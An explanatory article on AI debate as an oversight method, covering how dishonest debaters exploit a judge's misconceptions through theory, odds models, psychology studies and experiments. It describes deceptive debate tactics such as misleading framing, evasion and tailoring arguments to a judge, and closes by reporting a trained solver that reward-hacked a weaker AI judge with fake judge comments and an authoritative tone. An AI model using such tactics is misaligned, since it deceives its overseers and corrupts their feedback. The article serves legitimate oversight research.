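# How dishonest AI debaters exploit a judge's false beliefs

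## AI debate and the judge who is already mistaken

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which of them is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* while at OpenAI, and researchers have since tried it with both people and language models as judges. Judges bring existing beliefs to the debate, some of them false, so a judge may already believe part of the falsehood that a debater has to defend.

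Debate is meant to address a weakness in how developers train AI systems. People compare a system's outputs and say which they prefer, and training then makes the preferred sort of output more likely. This works for tasks a person can demonstrate, such as labelling a picture, and for tasks a person can't do but can judge. For example, hardly anyone can steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but almost anyone can see whether it landed one. Irving and colleagues were worried about tasks beyond these, where an answer looks fine but contains a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be wrong, so someone would have to criticise the criticism, and so on. In a debate, two AI systems carry out this back-and-forth in front of a judge.

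Proponents of AI debate liked to compare it to the board game Go. A beginner can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but if two equally strong programs play on from that move to the end, the beginner can count the score.

### How a debate runs

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so neither debater benefits from going easy on its opponent.

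OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the idea, *AI safety via debate*, gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska. The other says Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, a problem the judge hadn't thought of, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing every consideration for and against each place, and the hope is that strong opponents will choose the line that decides the question.

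In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may even choose the same one, so the rules don't require either to lie. In experiments, the experimenter usually assigns one debater the true answer and the other the false one instead, as Irving and colleagues did in their own tests. The terms "honest debater" and "dishonest debater" refer to these assignments, not to what either system believes. Both debaters are often copies of the same model.

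The judge also needs a rule for picking the winner. Irving and colleagues suggested rewarding whoever "said the most useful true thing". Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a stricter rule in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where they used debate to train models on feedback from an AI judge. In one of their prompts for mathematics problems, they tell the judge to ignore persuasive language and consider only whether the debater's original answer is correct. The debater may use well-known undergraduate facts without proof, but if it relies on an advanced result without proving it, the judge must mark the solution wrong. The judge decides which results count as well known, so even under this strict rule the outcome depends partly on what the judge takes to be common knowledge.

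Wrong verdicts are harmful because the verdict determines the debaters' reward during training. A debater that wins with a false answer becomes more likely to argue that way again. After training, the developer can skip the debate and use the system's opening answer, but the judge's mistakes will already have affected how the system answers.

To test whether having an opposing debater helps the judge, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge questions it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the consultant argues for the correct answer with 50% probability, so a judge who always believes the consultant does no better than chance. Several later teams adopted this version. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen,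 Rein and Michael, 2024) added a variant called double consultancy, in which the judge reads the case for each answer side by side, but neither advocate has seen what the other wrote. If judges do better with debate than with double consultancy, the likely reason is that debaters can respond to each other.

### The conjecture of 2018

Irving and colleagues' proposal rests on the claim that, in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They illustrate it with a game in which two people can see a photograph and the judge can't. Alice truthfully says that it shows a cat, and that a certain small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob has to say it is a dog, so he explains the green as a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another explanation to defend the last one, and each has to fit everything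 around it. Alice needs to find only one place where an explanation doesn't fit. When they reach a pixel they disagree about, Alice uses her one chance to reveal a pixel to the judge, and she wins.

If the claim holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues said that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question. Their theoretical argument that it could hold reveals what they assumed about the judge.

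Suppose the judge is a fast computer program H, which takes a question q and some statements and returns 1 for "true" or 0 for "false". With no help, the judge can settle only the questions that H(q) answers directly. If one AI system may offer a supporting statement x, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Add an opponent who replies with y, and the first debater wins only if

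∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if there is some statement x that survives every possible reply y. Each further turn adds another layer of "there is" and "for every". When the number of turns may grow with the size of the question (polynomially, in the technical phrase), perfect debaters can lead a fast judge to the right answer on any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and they include perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns. On paper, then, a weak judge can supervise something enormously stronger.

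But every one of these formulas ends in H, the judge's verdict. By the theorem, there is a judge for each problem that makes the method work, but people who supervise real systems have to use the judges available to them. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their theory treats judges as "limited but free of error". If judges can err, the guarantee no longer holds. If H returns 1 for some false statement x no matter what y the opponent offers, the dishonest debater can win by playing x, however well the opponent debates.

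Irving and colleagues' one machine experiment illustrates this on a small scale. The judge was an image classifier that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from six lit pixels. Shown six such pixels at random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Two debaters who could see the whole image then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit to which it had committed in advance. The honest debater won 88.9% of these games, a large gain for the judge. The lies that still succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that the rules favoured these lies, because the natural way to prove that a digit isn't an 8 is to show a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke, and the debaters could reveal only lit pixels. The honest debater therefore couldn't show the evidence it needed. A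 digit classifier is very different from a person with opinions, so the result is suggestive at most.

### Three different ways to fail

A judge can get a debate wrong because they lack information, hold a false belief, or can't follow the reasoning. People who write about debate sometimes group these problems under the term "weak judge", but they need quite different remedies.

Lack of information is the easiest kind of judge failure for experimenters to produce. Nobody yet has debaters that reliably out-think their judges at everything, so Irving and colleagues proposed using debaters that know more than the judge instead. Michael and colleagues did this by letting the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, a design known as information asymmetry. Such a judge has no particular reason to favour either answer, and one relevant fact may be enough to decide the question if the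 judge has grounds to trust it.

A judge who holds a false belief starts the debate on the wrong side. Irving and colleagues ask whether any reply can change the judge's mind if a debater opens with a falsehood the judge already accepts. They also noticed a less obvious problem, which is that a debate draws attention to the points on which the debaters disagree, but the honest argument may depend on a premise that both debaters know is true and the judge rejects. In many designs the judge reads without responding, so the honest debater may never find out which step the judge rejected.

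The third judge may have all the facts and no misconceptions, and still be unable to follow the debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in which one side claims that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729, but the judge doesn't know most of the words in it. They also imagine a debate of a hundred statements before a judge who can keep only three in mind at a time.

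Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, found obfuscated arguments when they ran debates between people on physics problems. The dishonest debater builds an argument so long that neither side can locate the fatal error in it, and the honest debater can say only that there must be one somewhere. The judge has no good way to tell such an argument from a long honest one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposed a protocol against this problem, but a judge with a misconception can go wrong even on a two-line argument.

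Success against one kind of failure is poor evidence of success against another. For example, a protocol that helps judges who haven't read a story may do little for judges who confidently misremember it.

### A judge who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote a hundred questions on ten scientific and technological subjects to study judges who already hold a false belief. Before the debate, a human judge picks one of two general statements. For supersonic flight, the choice is between the statement that humans have developed aircraft that can travel at or above the speed of sound and the statement that they have not managed to build any that do so reliably. Carro and colleagues call a judge who picks the true statement grounded and a judge who picks the false one erroneous.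 For AI judges, they mostly wrote the belief into the model's instructions.

The label "erroneous" covers wrong guesses as well as settled misconceptions, because participants must pick one of the two statements even if they have never thought about supersonic flight. The judge discussed below really does believe that no such aircraft has ever existed.

The debate is about the narrower question of what the United States did about commercial supersonic aviation in the 1970s. The true answer is that it banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false answer is that it funded exploratory research, concluded that such flight wasn't viable, and later turned to other things. Carro and colleagues matched the two answers in length and detail, and wrote the false one to follow naturally from the false general belief.

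The judge can favour one answer without knowing anything about American aviation policy, because they believe that nobody ever built a working supersonic aircraft. If that were true, there would have been no market to restrict and a ban would have been strange, whereas a failed research programme is what one would expect. The dishonest debater makes this argument in the first round: "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The inference is good given the judge's belief, so the honest debater has to challenge the premise, which the dishonest debater never had to establish because the judge already believed it.

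That takes several facts, and the judge has none of them. The honest debater must show that supersonic aircraft existed, that at least one carried paying passengers, that the United States prohibited such flights, and that the prohibition cost the business something. Its opening statement tries to do all this in one paragraph. Concorde, a British-French airliner, entered commercial service in 1976. The United States had banned supersonic flights over its territory in 1973 because of sonic booms, and this shut Concorde out of profitable coast-to-coast routes. The dates leave a gap for the other side, since on the honest debater's own account the ban came three years before the first commercial service, which makes "existing market" a slightly generous description. (No outside expert checked the statements in the set.)

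The debaters also have no evidence to show the judge, such as a pixel from an image. Each gets three turns of at most 100 words, with no source text to quote from, and Carro and colleagues told their human participants not to look anything up. The judge therefore has only one debater's word against the other's about Concorde. A judge with no opinion might well be persuaded if one debater gives the name, the dates and the reason for the ban while the other offers only a general denial. A judge who holds the misconception may think the first debater invented those details. The reasoning is short enough for almost anyone to follow, so a wrong verdict here is hard to explain by the judge's lack of capacity.

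In this experiment, Carro and colleagues told the debaters nothing about the judge's beliefs and instructed each one to argue consistently from the general statement behind its answer. The experimenters, not the dishonest debater, matched the lie to the judge's misconception. Whether debaters would learn to do this themselves if training rewarded winning is a separate question.

A researcher could test whether a false belief decides the verdict by giving the same transcript to two judges of equal ability, one with no view about supersonic aircraft and one who thinks they never existed. If the judge with no view picks the true answer and the mistaken judge picks the false one, the belief has made the difference. If both pick the false answer, the cause is probably something else, perhaps a weak case from the honest debater. The mistaken judge might be corrected by a better argument, evidence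 that doesn't depend on a debater's word, different rules for the debate, or other judges who don't share the mistake. What works may vary with the judge, since Carro and colleagues found that debate made their human judges more accurate on average and had mixed effects on their AI judges.

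## How a false belief enters the verdict

Two judges can read the same debate about supersonic aircraft, reason equally well, and pick different winners. To see how, we can treat a judge as someone who gives each belief a probability and uses Bayes' rule to revise it as evidence comes in. The rule is easiest to use with odds. A judge who holds a belief at 0.9 thinks it is nine times more likely to be true than false, so the odds are 9 to 1. The judge's odds before the debate are called the prior odds. The strength of a piece of evidence against the belief is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the judge would be to see that evidence if the belief were false than if it were true. Dividing the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds, the judge's odds after seeing the evidence.

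### The supersonic debate in numbers

The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose the judge believes at 0.9 that nobody ever built a working supersonic aircraft. If that belief is true, the judge gives a probability of 0.8 to the dishonest debater's answer, that the United States researched supersonic flight and gave up. If the belief is false, the judge gives that answer only 0.1. Before either debater has said anything, the false answer stands at

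0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

Suppose that both debaters only make assertions. The honest debater says that Concorde carried paying passengers, and the dishonest debater says that no such service existed. Each is assigned an answer to defend and would make its claim whether or not it was true, so the claims give the judge almost no evidence. The ratio is close to 1, the odds barely change, and the dishonest debater wins at 0.73 with a case no better than its opponent's. Its argument that you can't ban something that doesn't exist isn't evidence either, though it may prompt a judge to apply a belief they hadn't yet connected with the question. In practice, assertions probably provide a little evidence, since an opponent may be able to expose an invented detail.

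Suppose next that the honest debater has real evidence against the general belief, with a likelihood ratio of 20. The judge's odds on that belief fall from 9:1 to 0.45:1, a probability of 0.31. The probability of the false answer falls to about 0.32, and the honest debater wins. If the judge had started with a probability of 0.99 for the belief, or odds of 99:1, the same evidence would lower the odds only to about 5:1. The false answer would still have a probability of 0.68, and the honest debater would lose.

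| Belief that no such aircraft existed, before | False answer, before | Belief after evidence with a ratio of 20 | False answer, after | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no opinion) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.13 | honest debater |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.32 | honest debater |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.68 | dishonest debater |

The second and third judges start out giving the false answer nearly the same probability, 0.73 and 0.79, so asking them which answer they favour would hardly tell them apart. But the honest debater needs evidence with a ratio of about 7 to win over the second judge and about 74 to win over the third. Several weaker pieces can be enough if they are independent, because their ratios then multiply. Three such pieces with a ratio of 4.2 each would win over the third judge. But if the judge suspects the honest debater of making up one detail about Concorde, they will probably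 suspect the other details too, and the pieces are then not independent.

The honest debater could also leave the general belief alone and offer evidence about the ban itself. That looks much easier with these numbers. Even the third judge starts by giving the true answer a 21% chance, so the honest debater would win with direct evidence that has a ratio of 4. But the figure of 0.8 favors the honest side. The true answer mentions an existing market, and a judge who is sure there were no aircraft might well put the false answer at 0.99 instead. The direct evidence would then need a ratio of about 52.

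Carro and colleagues report that judges who endorse the false general belief are more likely to endorse the false specific claim, so the link is real, although its size here is made up. The calculation also distinguishes the three kinds of judge. A judge with no opinion has prior odds near 1 to 1, and a judge with a misconception has lopsided ones. A judge who can't follow the reasoning may start with any prior odds but can't work out what the evidence is worth, and the odds model doesn't describe that judge.

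### What changes when the debaters choose the evidence

In a debate, two opponents choose the evidence. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) works out the consequences in a simplified game called feature debate. The world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question is what value some function f of those features takes. In the digit experiment, for instance, the features would be pixels and the question would be which digit they form. Both debaters see the whole list. Each states an answer, and then they take turns revealing one feature at a time, with N turns each.

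The judge can check one feature per debate. Kovařík and Carey reason that an opponent would point out any lie about a feature and that the judge would then test it and punish the liar, so they let the debaters make only true statements. The dishonest debater can still mislead the judge by choosing what to reveal. The judge starts with a prior over possible worlds, updates it correctly on each feature, and ends with an estimate of the answer,

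f̂ = E[ f | the revealed features ].

If the debaters answer a₁ and a₂ and the judge's final estimate is f̂, the first debater receives |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁| and the second receives the negative of that, so the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's estimate scores higher. The judge makes one mistake in its reasoning, which is to treat the revealed features as if they had turned up by chance when a debater picked them.

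A debater in this game does best by giving the answer that the judge will end up believing. That answer is true only if the judge's final estimate is true. Kovařík and Carey call a debate "truth-promoting" when optimal play leads only to true answers, and they prove that a debate is truth-promoting whenever the answer depends on no more than N features. Either debater can then reveal all of those features, whatever the other does, and the judge has nothing left to guess. If the answer depends on even one more feature, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

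The proof of the first result also works for a mistaken judge. Once the debaters have presented every relevant fact and the judge has accepted them, the judge's prior no longer matters, unless the judge had ruled those facts out completely. A misconception therefore distorts the verdict through the facts that the debate leaves unsettled, either because the turns ran out or because the judge couldn't check what the debaters said, as in the supersonic debate.

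### Three questions that defeat the honest debater

Kovařík and Carey construct three kinds of question on which feature debate goes badly. They call the first kind unfair because one side has more to show. In their example, the answer is "yes" only if K different features all have the value 1, so the honest debater has to reveal all K, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. The supersonic question is unfair in the same way, since the honest debater has four facts to establish. If the honest debater had three turns and could establish one fact per turn, one fact would be missing at the end. The judge's prior on that fact would then determine how far the verdict was from the truth. A judge who gave the missing fact an even chance would put the probability of the true answer at 0.5, but a judge who gave it a 10% chance would put it at 0.1.

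In an unstable debate, the outcome stays open until the last turn. Kovařík and Carey's example asks whether the number of features with the value 1 is odd or even, so any single feature can reverse the answer. A judge who thinks 0 and 1 are equally likely stays at 0.5 until the last relevant feature is revealed, and if neither debater can reveal them all, the best answer for both is an uninformative 0.5. Another judge might expect nearly every feature to be 0. Because of this lopsided prior, the judge is confident after each turn that no more 1s are coming, and swings to the opposite answer with the same confidence when another one appears.

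The last kind of question allows distracting evidence. The dishonest debater reveals an unlikely problem with the honest answer. The problem has a fix, but the judge thinks the fix is equally unlikely, so the judge's estimate drops to zero until the honest debater uses a turn to reveal the fix. With enough such problems, the honest debater runs out of turns. A judge who knew that these problems usually have fixes would barely react. The three-year gap between the ban and Concorde's first commercial service could serve as such a distraction, because it sounds damaging and takes part of a turn to explain.

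In all three constructions, the judge's prior matches how often each kind of world occurs, and the judge goes wrong in the worst cases, when the world happens to be unfavourable. Kovařík and Carey note that the same behaviour "might become the norm with a biased judge". They suggest modelling such a judge by replacing the true prior with a false one, but leave the analysis to later work. The difference matters for training because a judge with an accurate prior is only occasionally unlucky, while a judge who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is at a disadvantage in the same direction on every question about them.

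They do solve one case in which the effect of a false prior is easy to read off. If the pieces of evidence are independent of one another given the answer, their effects add up once the odds are turned into logarithms:

final log-odds = prior log-odds + strongest N pieces for − strongest N pieces against.

This is the same calculation as in the supersonic example, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying ratios. In base 10, a belief held with probability 0.9 has log odds of 0.95, a belief held at 0.99 has log odds of 2.0, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 has a log of 1.3. A misconception therefore gives the dishonest debater a fixed head start, which the honest debater has to overcome with evidence.

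Kovařík and Carey also suggest that a debate is probably far from truth-promoting if swapping the order in which the debaters speak makes a large difference to their rewards. But this test can miss a misconception. When the evidence is independent, the order makes no difference, however wrong the judge's prior is, so a developer could run the check, find no problem, and still be rewarding false answers.

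### People also mark down the evidence

In the odds model, the judge uses the prior only once, to set the starting point. Psychologists have long suspected that people use it again when they decide how good the evidence is. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) proposed that people accept evidence for their own view at face value and examine evidence against it critically. They called this biased assimilation.

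Researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and selected 48 with firm views, half in favour and half opposed. Each student read two fabricated studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other finding that they don't, along with criticisms of the methods and replies to them. Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence as better conducted, by 3.1 points on a scale from −8 to 8, and more convincing, by 3.2. Opponents rated the other study higher on the same two measures, by 1.8 and 2.2 points. After reading both, supporters said they favoured the death penalty more than before, by 1.5 points, and opponents said they favoured it less, by 1.7.

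When the students had seen only a study's results, both groups reported moving towards those results. Opponents moved 0.4 points towards the death penalty after the study that found deterrence. After reading the details, the criticisms and the replies, they reported that the same study had moved them 0.9 points away from the death penalty. A debate also gives the judge an objection to every piece of evidence, so a judge who wants a reason to dismiss the honest debater's case will find one.

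Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online with 118 people and got much the same ratings. But they dispute Lord and his colleagues' conclusion about changes of mind. The 1979 study had no control group, because every student saw the same mixture of evidence, and the students estimated their own change instead of answering the same question before and after. Guess and Coppock therefore ran a larger experiment that randomly varied how many studies people saw on each side. On a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence, people with moderate starting views moved up by about 0.25 for each study that found deterrence and down by 0.24 for each study against it. Among the 183 people with extreme starting views, the estimates were 0.15 up and 0.31 down, though the first was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The estimated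 changes are small, but they are in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, also found that people seldom become more extreme after reading mixed evidence.

*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, thought of more ways to refute them, and judged them weaker as a result. Deans-Browne and Singmann compared the effects of belief and argument quality in a *Cognition* article dated 2026. According to Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, their participants rated how true they thought eight political claims were, such as that abortion should be legal in the United States, and then rated the quality of an argument about each. Good arguments gave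 strong statistical or causal evidence, while bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Participants could tell good from bad, but whether they agreed with an argument affected their ratings roughly three times as much as its quality did.

Two of the follow-up experiments rule out simple explanations. In one, half of the participants rated the arguments before being asked what they believed, and the result was the same. In the other, left-leaning and right-leaning versions of an argument used essentially the same sentences in a different order but reached opposite conclusions. People on each side still preferred their own side's version, so the conclusion must have affected how they rated the rest of the argument.

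The figure of three depends on how bad the bad arguments were. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller gap in a separate experiment with 152 people. On a six-point scale, ratings differed by 1.95 points between the two ends of the belief scale and by 1.45 points between an appeal to authority and a good argument. People who disagreed with the conclusion gave lower ratings throughout, but there was no sign that belief changed how much a better argument raised ratings. This fits the odds model fairly well and is mildly encouraging for an honest debater facing a judge who disagrees.

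These findings concern how people rate an argument, but a verdict depends on how far the argument moves them. Someone can think poorly of a study that reports a perpetual motion machine and still give it the small amount of weight it deserves. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, even argue that people can move further apart on the same evidence without evaluating it in a biased way. The debate's outcome depends on whether a mistaken judge gives the honest debater's evidence a lower ratio than it deserves, perhaps from doubt about its source. Even a modest discount could change the verdict. If the judge at 0.9 treats the evidence as having a ratio of 5 instead of 20, the false answer finishes at 0.55 and wins. The size of any such discount is unknown for a judge who is merely misinformed about aircraft, because the participants in these studies were mostly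 reading about political questions on which they had taken sides, with no opponent answering each argument.

### Why the matter needs experiments

In the odds model, the verdict flips if the judge's belief is 0.99 instead of 0.9, or if the evidence has a ratio of 5 instead of 20. No theorem about debate can supply these numbers, because they are facts about the people judging. Irving and Askell made a more general version of this argument in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), soon after Irving helped propose debate. They wrote that training AI systems to do what people want depends on human rationality, emotion and bias, and that only experiments can resolve the uncertainties about these.

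They also thought the experiments should begin without waiting for better AI. In the longer version of their argument in the forum post *OpenAI on why we need social scientists*, they point out that safety research often used simple tasks such as video games and gridworlds, while problems on the human side might show up only in realistic settings, such as an ordinary-language discussion of a question involving people's values. Debates between people, like Barnes and Christiano's, are one way to run such experiments.

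Seven years later, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Confirmation Bias* that researchers had still done little empirical work on cognitive biases in this setting. They describe the ideal judge as someone with neutral priors who doesn't know which side the untrusted AI system favours, and they tested people in less ideal conditions. The 106 participants answered two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from the constructed language Lojban. They saw an answer written by GPT-4 and could then research it online. Half also got guidance from GPT-4 on what to look up, which gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong.

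The prior belief that mattered there may have been people's expectation that the AI system is right most of the time, more than any belief about surgery or contract law. The participants also had no second AI system arguing against the first. In a smaller preliminary experiment with an older model, Recchia and colleagues showed some people a short argument for each answer. Those people were right 73% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone, a difference that could be due to chance. With only one argument per side, neither debater could reply to the other, so the experiment left out the part of debate that might correct a mistaken judge.

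## How debaters come to argue from what the judge believes

In the supersonic debate, the experimenters wrote a false answer to suit the judge's misconception. In actual use, the dishonest debater would need to form some idea of what the judge believes on its own and choose an answer or argument that fits. Winning would then have to make it more likely to do the same again. Researchers have studied each of these steps, but mostly in separate experiments and mostly without a judge who holds a false factual belief.

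### Finding out what the judge believes

A debater's instructions may describe the judge. The judge's questions can also reveal a belief, as they might in a consultancy. Otherwise, the debater can guess what the judge believes. Language models are trained on text that people wrote, and a good deal of it discusses popular errors, so a model may well be able to identify an answer as both false and widely believed.

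Training can also lead a debater to argue from what the judge believes, even if the debater never forms a model of the judge. Training rewards winning answers, so a debater that always faces the same judge will drift towards whatever that judge accepts.

How common a misconception has to be before it pays depends on whether the debater can tell judges apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the false answer beats the true one in 90% of debates before judges who hold the misconception and in 20% of debates before judges who don't. If a share m of the judges hold it, the false answer wins overall with probability

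0.9m + 0.2(1 − m),

which is more than half once m exceeds 0.43. A debater that can't tell the judges apart will therefore do better with the truth unless the misconception is fairly common. If only a tenth of the judges hold it, always giving the true answer wins 73% of debates. But a debater that recognises the mistaken judges can give them the false answer and everyone else the true one, which wins 81%. Even a rare misconception is then worth exploiting, which is a reason to keep information about the judge away from the debaters.

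### Choosing the side that suits the judge

A year before their supersonic study, Carro, Mester and colleagues tested what debaters do with a description of the judge (*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, 2025). They let the debater choose which answer to defend. The debaters were four models from 2024 and 2025: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

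The questions had no factual answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time, and the rest were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Carro and colleagues asked four models each of 300 questions five times and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and kept the 145 on which all four models stayed consistent.

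For each question, the researchers described a judge who would probably disagree with the model. If a model put duty ahead of retribution, for example, they described a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. The prompt gave the model this description, told it to convince the judge, and asked which side it wanted to argue.

All four models gave up their own answer much more often when they had a description of the judge than when they had none. Carro and colleagues compared the paired choices with McNemar's test and got a p-value below 0.0001 in both debate and consultancy, so chance is not a plausible explanation, though the p-value doesn't measure the size of the shift. Having an opponent didn't reliably make the models switch less. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

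A lawyer who knew the judge would do much the same, and a model that argues for another moral view isn't defending a factual error. The experiment shows that these models could work out which side a described person would favour and acted on it when told to win. It doesn't show whether they would as readily choose to defend a falsehood about Concorde.

The switch also brought no reward in this experiment. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which decided the debates, didn't play the character in the description and had instructions to be objective. All four debaters earned higher Elo ratings (chess-style scores based on wins and losses) when they argued for their own answer. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

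The judge's own opinions are another possible explanation. In debates where both sides spoke at once, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, and on average 84.5% of them favoured the same answer, regardless of which models were arguing. Some of that agreement must come from easy dilemmas, such as whether a judge should take a bribe, but Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs also played a substantial role. If language models tend to share opinions, a debater arguing for its own belief was often arguing for the judge's as well, which may partly explain the higher ratings.

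Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5-chat compare pairs of arguments that the same model had written on the same question, one for its own answer and one against. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the argument against the model's own belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported (p < 0.0001 for all three), even though such arguments won less often. A judge therefore can't expect an insincere argument to look poorly made. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a view one rejects may take more effort and produce a more elaborate case, as it does in people who lie, but they leave open whether this applies to AI systems.

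### Tactics from debates between people

After choosing a side, the debater still has to defend it against an opponent who knows it is wrong. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes how people did this in experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, part of the same work that uncovered obfuscated arguments. The team wanted its honest debaters to face the most devious strategies it could find.

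The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require understanding concepts but little calculation. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same because the cube displaces its own weight in water, the ice melts into that same weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing.

Barnes and colleagues wanted questions that the debaters could reliably answer but that smart, attentive judges often got wrong. Judges will get such questions wrong if they have a false intuition or if they are lost, and the team also wanted concepts that judges found unfamiliar and confusing. The debates therefore show how a skilled liar handles an outmatched judge, and only some of the findings apply to a judge with a misconception.

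Misleading framing carries over most directly. The dishonest debater breaks the problem down wrongly, then makes true claims that lead to the wrong answer. With the ice cube, the debater could point out that the cube takes up more room than the water it melts into, and that the air in the bubble escapes, so the level must fall. Both premises are true, but the argument counts the whole cube, when only the part below the surface was pushing water aside. A judge who already thinks the puzzle is about the size of the cube will find nothing to object to. The honest debater has no false statement to correct and must get the judge to see the problem differently. Barnes and colleagues noticed that debates seemed to go worse when the dishonest debater built the case and the honest one could only attack it.

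The other early problem was that dishonest debaters evaded questions. When an honest debater asked about ice of uneven density, the dishonest one pretended not to understand and replied with a different question. Other dishonest debaters ignored questions or repeated the most appealing part of their argument in new words. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections had been answered. Even very capable and motivated judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, weren't reliable.

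Barnes and colleagues responded by making the debates recursive. The debaters chose one disputed claim and spent the next round only on that, and the judge's view of the last and narrowest claim decided the whole debate. This made it harder to change the subject, but it exposed a problem with ambiguity. An unfamiliar concept is hard to describe precisely in 250 characters, so a dishonest debater could later claim to have meant whatever was most convenient. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

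Barnes and colleagues then added cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, and the copies can't confer. The debater can ask several times and quote the most useful answer to the judge. A dishonest opponent must either settle every detail in advance, which gives the honest debater a fixed argument to attack, or risk contradicting itself. Developers can copy an AI system, and debates between people use teams of two for a similar effect. In theory, cross-examination expands the class of problems that a fast judge can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which computer scientists believe is larger. Barnes and colleagues thought it helped in practice too.

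The later rules also gave both sides the same opportunities. Both debaters moved at the same time, made a case of two to four claims, and could attack the other's case. The team aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

Most of these rules work against a debater who has to be vague or contradict itself, and a debater who argues from the judge's own misconception may not have to do either. The claim that no airline ever ran a supersonic service is short and precise, and every copy of the dishonest debater could repeat it consistently under cross-examination. The rule that both sides present their own case looks more useful here, because the honest debater can open with Concorde instead of using its turns to answer the opponent's case.

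### What the reward teaches

People in an experiment choose such tactics deliberately, but a model in training can pick them up just because they win debates. Earlier work on debate training, such as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used reading-comprehension questions and assigned each debater a side. Kenton and colleagues instead let the model give its own answer, so they could see whether training made its answers better or worse.

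One model, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both solver and critic. The solver answered a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange with eight separate votes and stayed fixed during training. If a fraction r of the votes went to the solver, the solver earned r and the critic earned 1 − r. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. Taking eight votes evens out the judge's random mistakes but not its systematic errors, which it makes predictably on a certain kind of question.

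When the solver trained without a critic, it learned to win by exploiting the judge's predictable errors instead of by being right. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It adopted an authoritative tone, declared some problems flawed, and wrote fake comments from the judge or a critic. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

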